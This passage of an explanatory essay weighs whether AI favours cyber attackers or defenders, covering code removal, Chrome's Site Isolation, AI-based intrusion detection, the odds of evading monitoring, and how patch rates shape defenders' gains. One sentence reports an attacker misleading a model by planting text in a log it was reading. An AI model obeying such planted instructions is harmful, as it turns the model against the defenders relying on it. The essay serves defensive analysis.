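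Removing code that outsiders can reach helps against every kind of flaw. Tailoring the Linux kernel to the needs of one system cut its attack surface by 50 to 85 per cent, and one firm used a language model to remove a fifth of the code in the remote-login program OpenSSH that strangers could reach before logging in. Removing code affects returns to skill much as mitigations do. In the example of the product with 500 components, one attacker got in 99 per cent of the time and another with a tenth of the skill got in 39 per cent of the time. If the maker removes three-quarters of the components, those rates fall to 72 and 12 per cent, so the better attacker succeeds six times as often as the other, up from 2.5 times.

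Isolation limits what an attacker gains after getting past the first barrier. Chrome's Site Isolation runs each website in its own process, so a malicious page cannot easily read data from the user's bank tab. It covers 94 bugs of that kind reported between 2014 and 2018, and new reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months.

The evidence is weaker for using AI to detect intruders. One seller says 80 per cent of its system's alerts over 120 days were correct. In another test, an AI system that sorted alerts missed at least 40 per cent of the real attacks in one scenario. In a third case, an attacker misled a model by planting text in a log it was reading. Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of the 15 measures against an attacker who uses AI, so the grades show how well each measure works in general.

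### Deceiving without being noticed

Detection is central to a broader dispute over whether AI favours attack or defence. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, argues that AI favours defence because intruders have to deceive their victims and avoid detection. An intruder on the album server has to look like an ordinary user or program throughout the theft.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder needs 20 separate actions to find and copy the valuable files, and each has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the owner. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If better monitoring raises the risk per action to 10 per cent, the chance falls to 12 per cent. The formula is the same as for exploit chains, but here a small improvement by the defender also greatly reduces the intruder's chance of success. An AI agent that makes clumsy guesses on a live network would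 therefore do badly, even if it writes exploits well in private.

The opposing case is that unreliable AI is more useful to attackers than to defenders. An attacker can test a faulty exploit on their own copy of the software, discard it and try again. A defender who installs a faulty patch may take down their own service, which owners of critical systems have reason to fear. On one benchmark, a language model working alone also introduced new vulnerabilities with its patches. Defenders are also slow to patch, so even a crude exploit that works after 12 hours can be useful if the owner takes 43 days to install the fix.

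Which argument is stronger depends on the attacker's aim. Maschmeyer's fits a spy in a closely watched network, where one mistake can end months of work. It is much weaker for a criminal running one script against 10,000 servers, who loses little when one owner notices. Mandiant found that intruders in espionage cases stayed for a long time, which suggests that many victims are not yet watching closely enough for his argument to apply.

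### The same search in different hands

Defenders also differ from one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which better search eventually helps the defender, assumes that the defender fixes every flaw they find. If the defender fixes only a share *f*, the attacker's expected number of zero-days becomes

A × (1 − *f* × D/N)

Suppose a product has 100 flaws and the attacker finds 90 of them. The table shows how many of those 90 the attacker can still use, and what the defender gains from a search that is 10 per cent better.

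| Share of found flaws the defender fixes | Defender finds 90 | Defender finds 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 94%, as for Big Sleep's reports | 14 | 6 |
| 25%, as for Anthropic's checked reports | 70 | 68 |

Searching slightly better lets a defender who fixes every flaw it finds remove nine-tenths of the attacker's remaining flaws, but does almost nothing for a defender who fixes only a quarter of what it finds. Shorter disclosure deadlines leave the second defender worse off, because attackers don't have to find flaws that are still unpatched when the details are published.

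A vendor that owns its code is closest to the top row. It can search before release, when nobody else has the program, and fix what it finds without waiting for someone else to read a report. Lbath and colleagues report that three vendors now ship fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. Money also helps. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

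Volunteer maintainers own their code too, but lack the time to fix it. Anthropic offers free scans of important open-source projects, but its *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with their serious reports, since many others are overwhelmed. For overwhelmed projects, better search only adds to the backlog. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, sees signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches has peaked, but Bressers of VulnCheck calls it the new normal for the foreseeable future.

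Operators, such as the firms that run the album software, cannot change its code and may have to wait for a fix that already exists. If the title flaw were in a picture library that the album software uses, the library's maintainers might fix it weeks before the album maker ships a new version. Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", CyberScoop reports. Until the new version ships, even an operator who knows exactly where the flaw is can only switch off uploads, isolate the server or watch it more closely.
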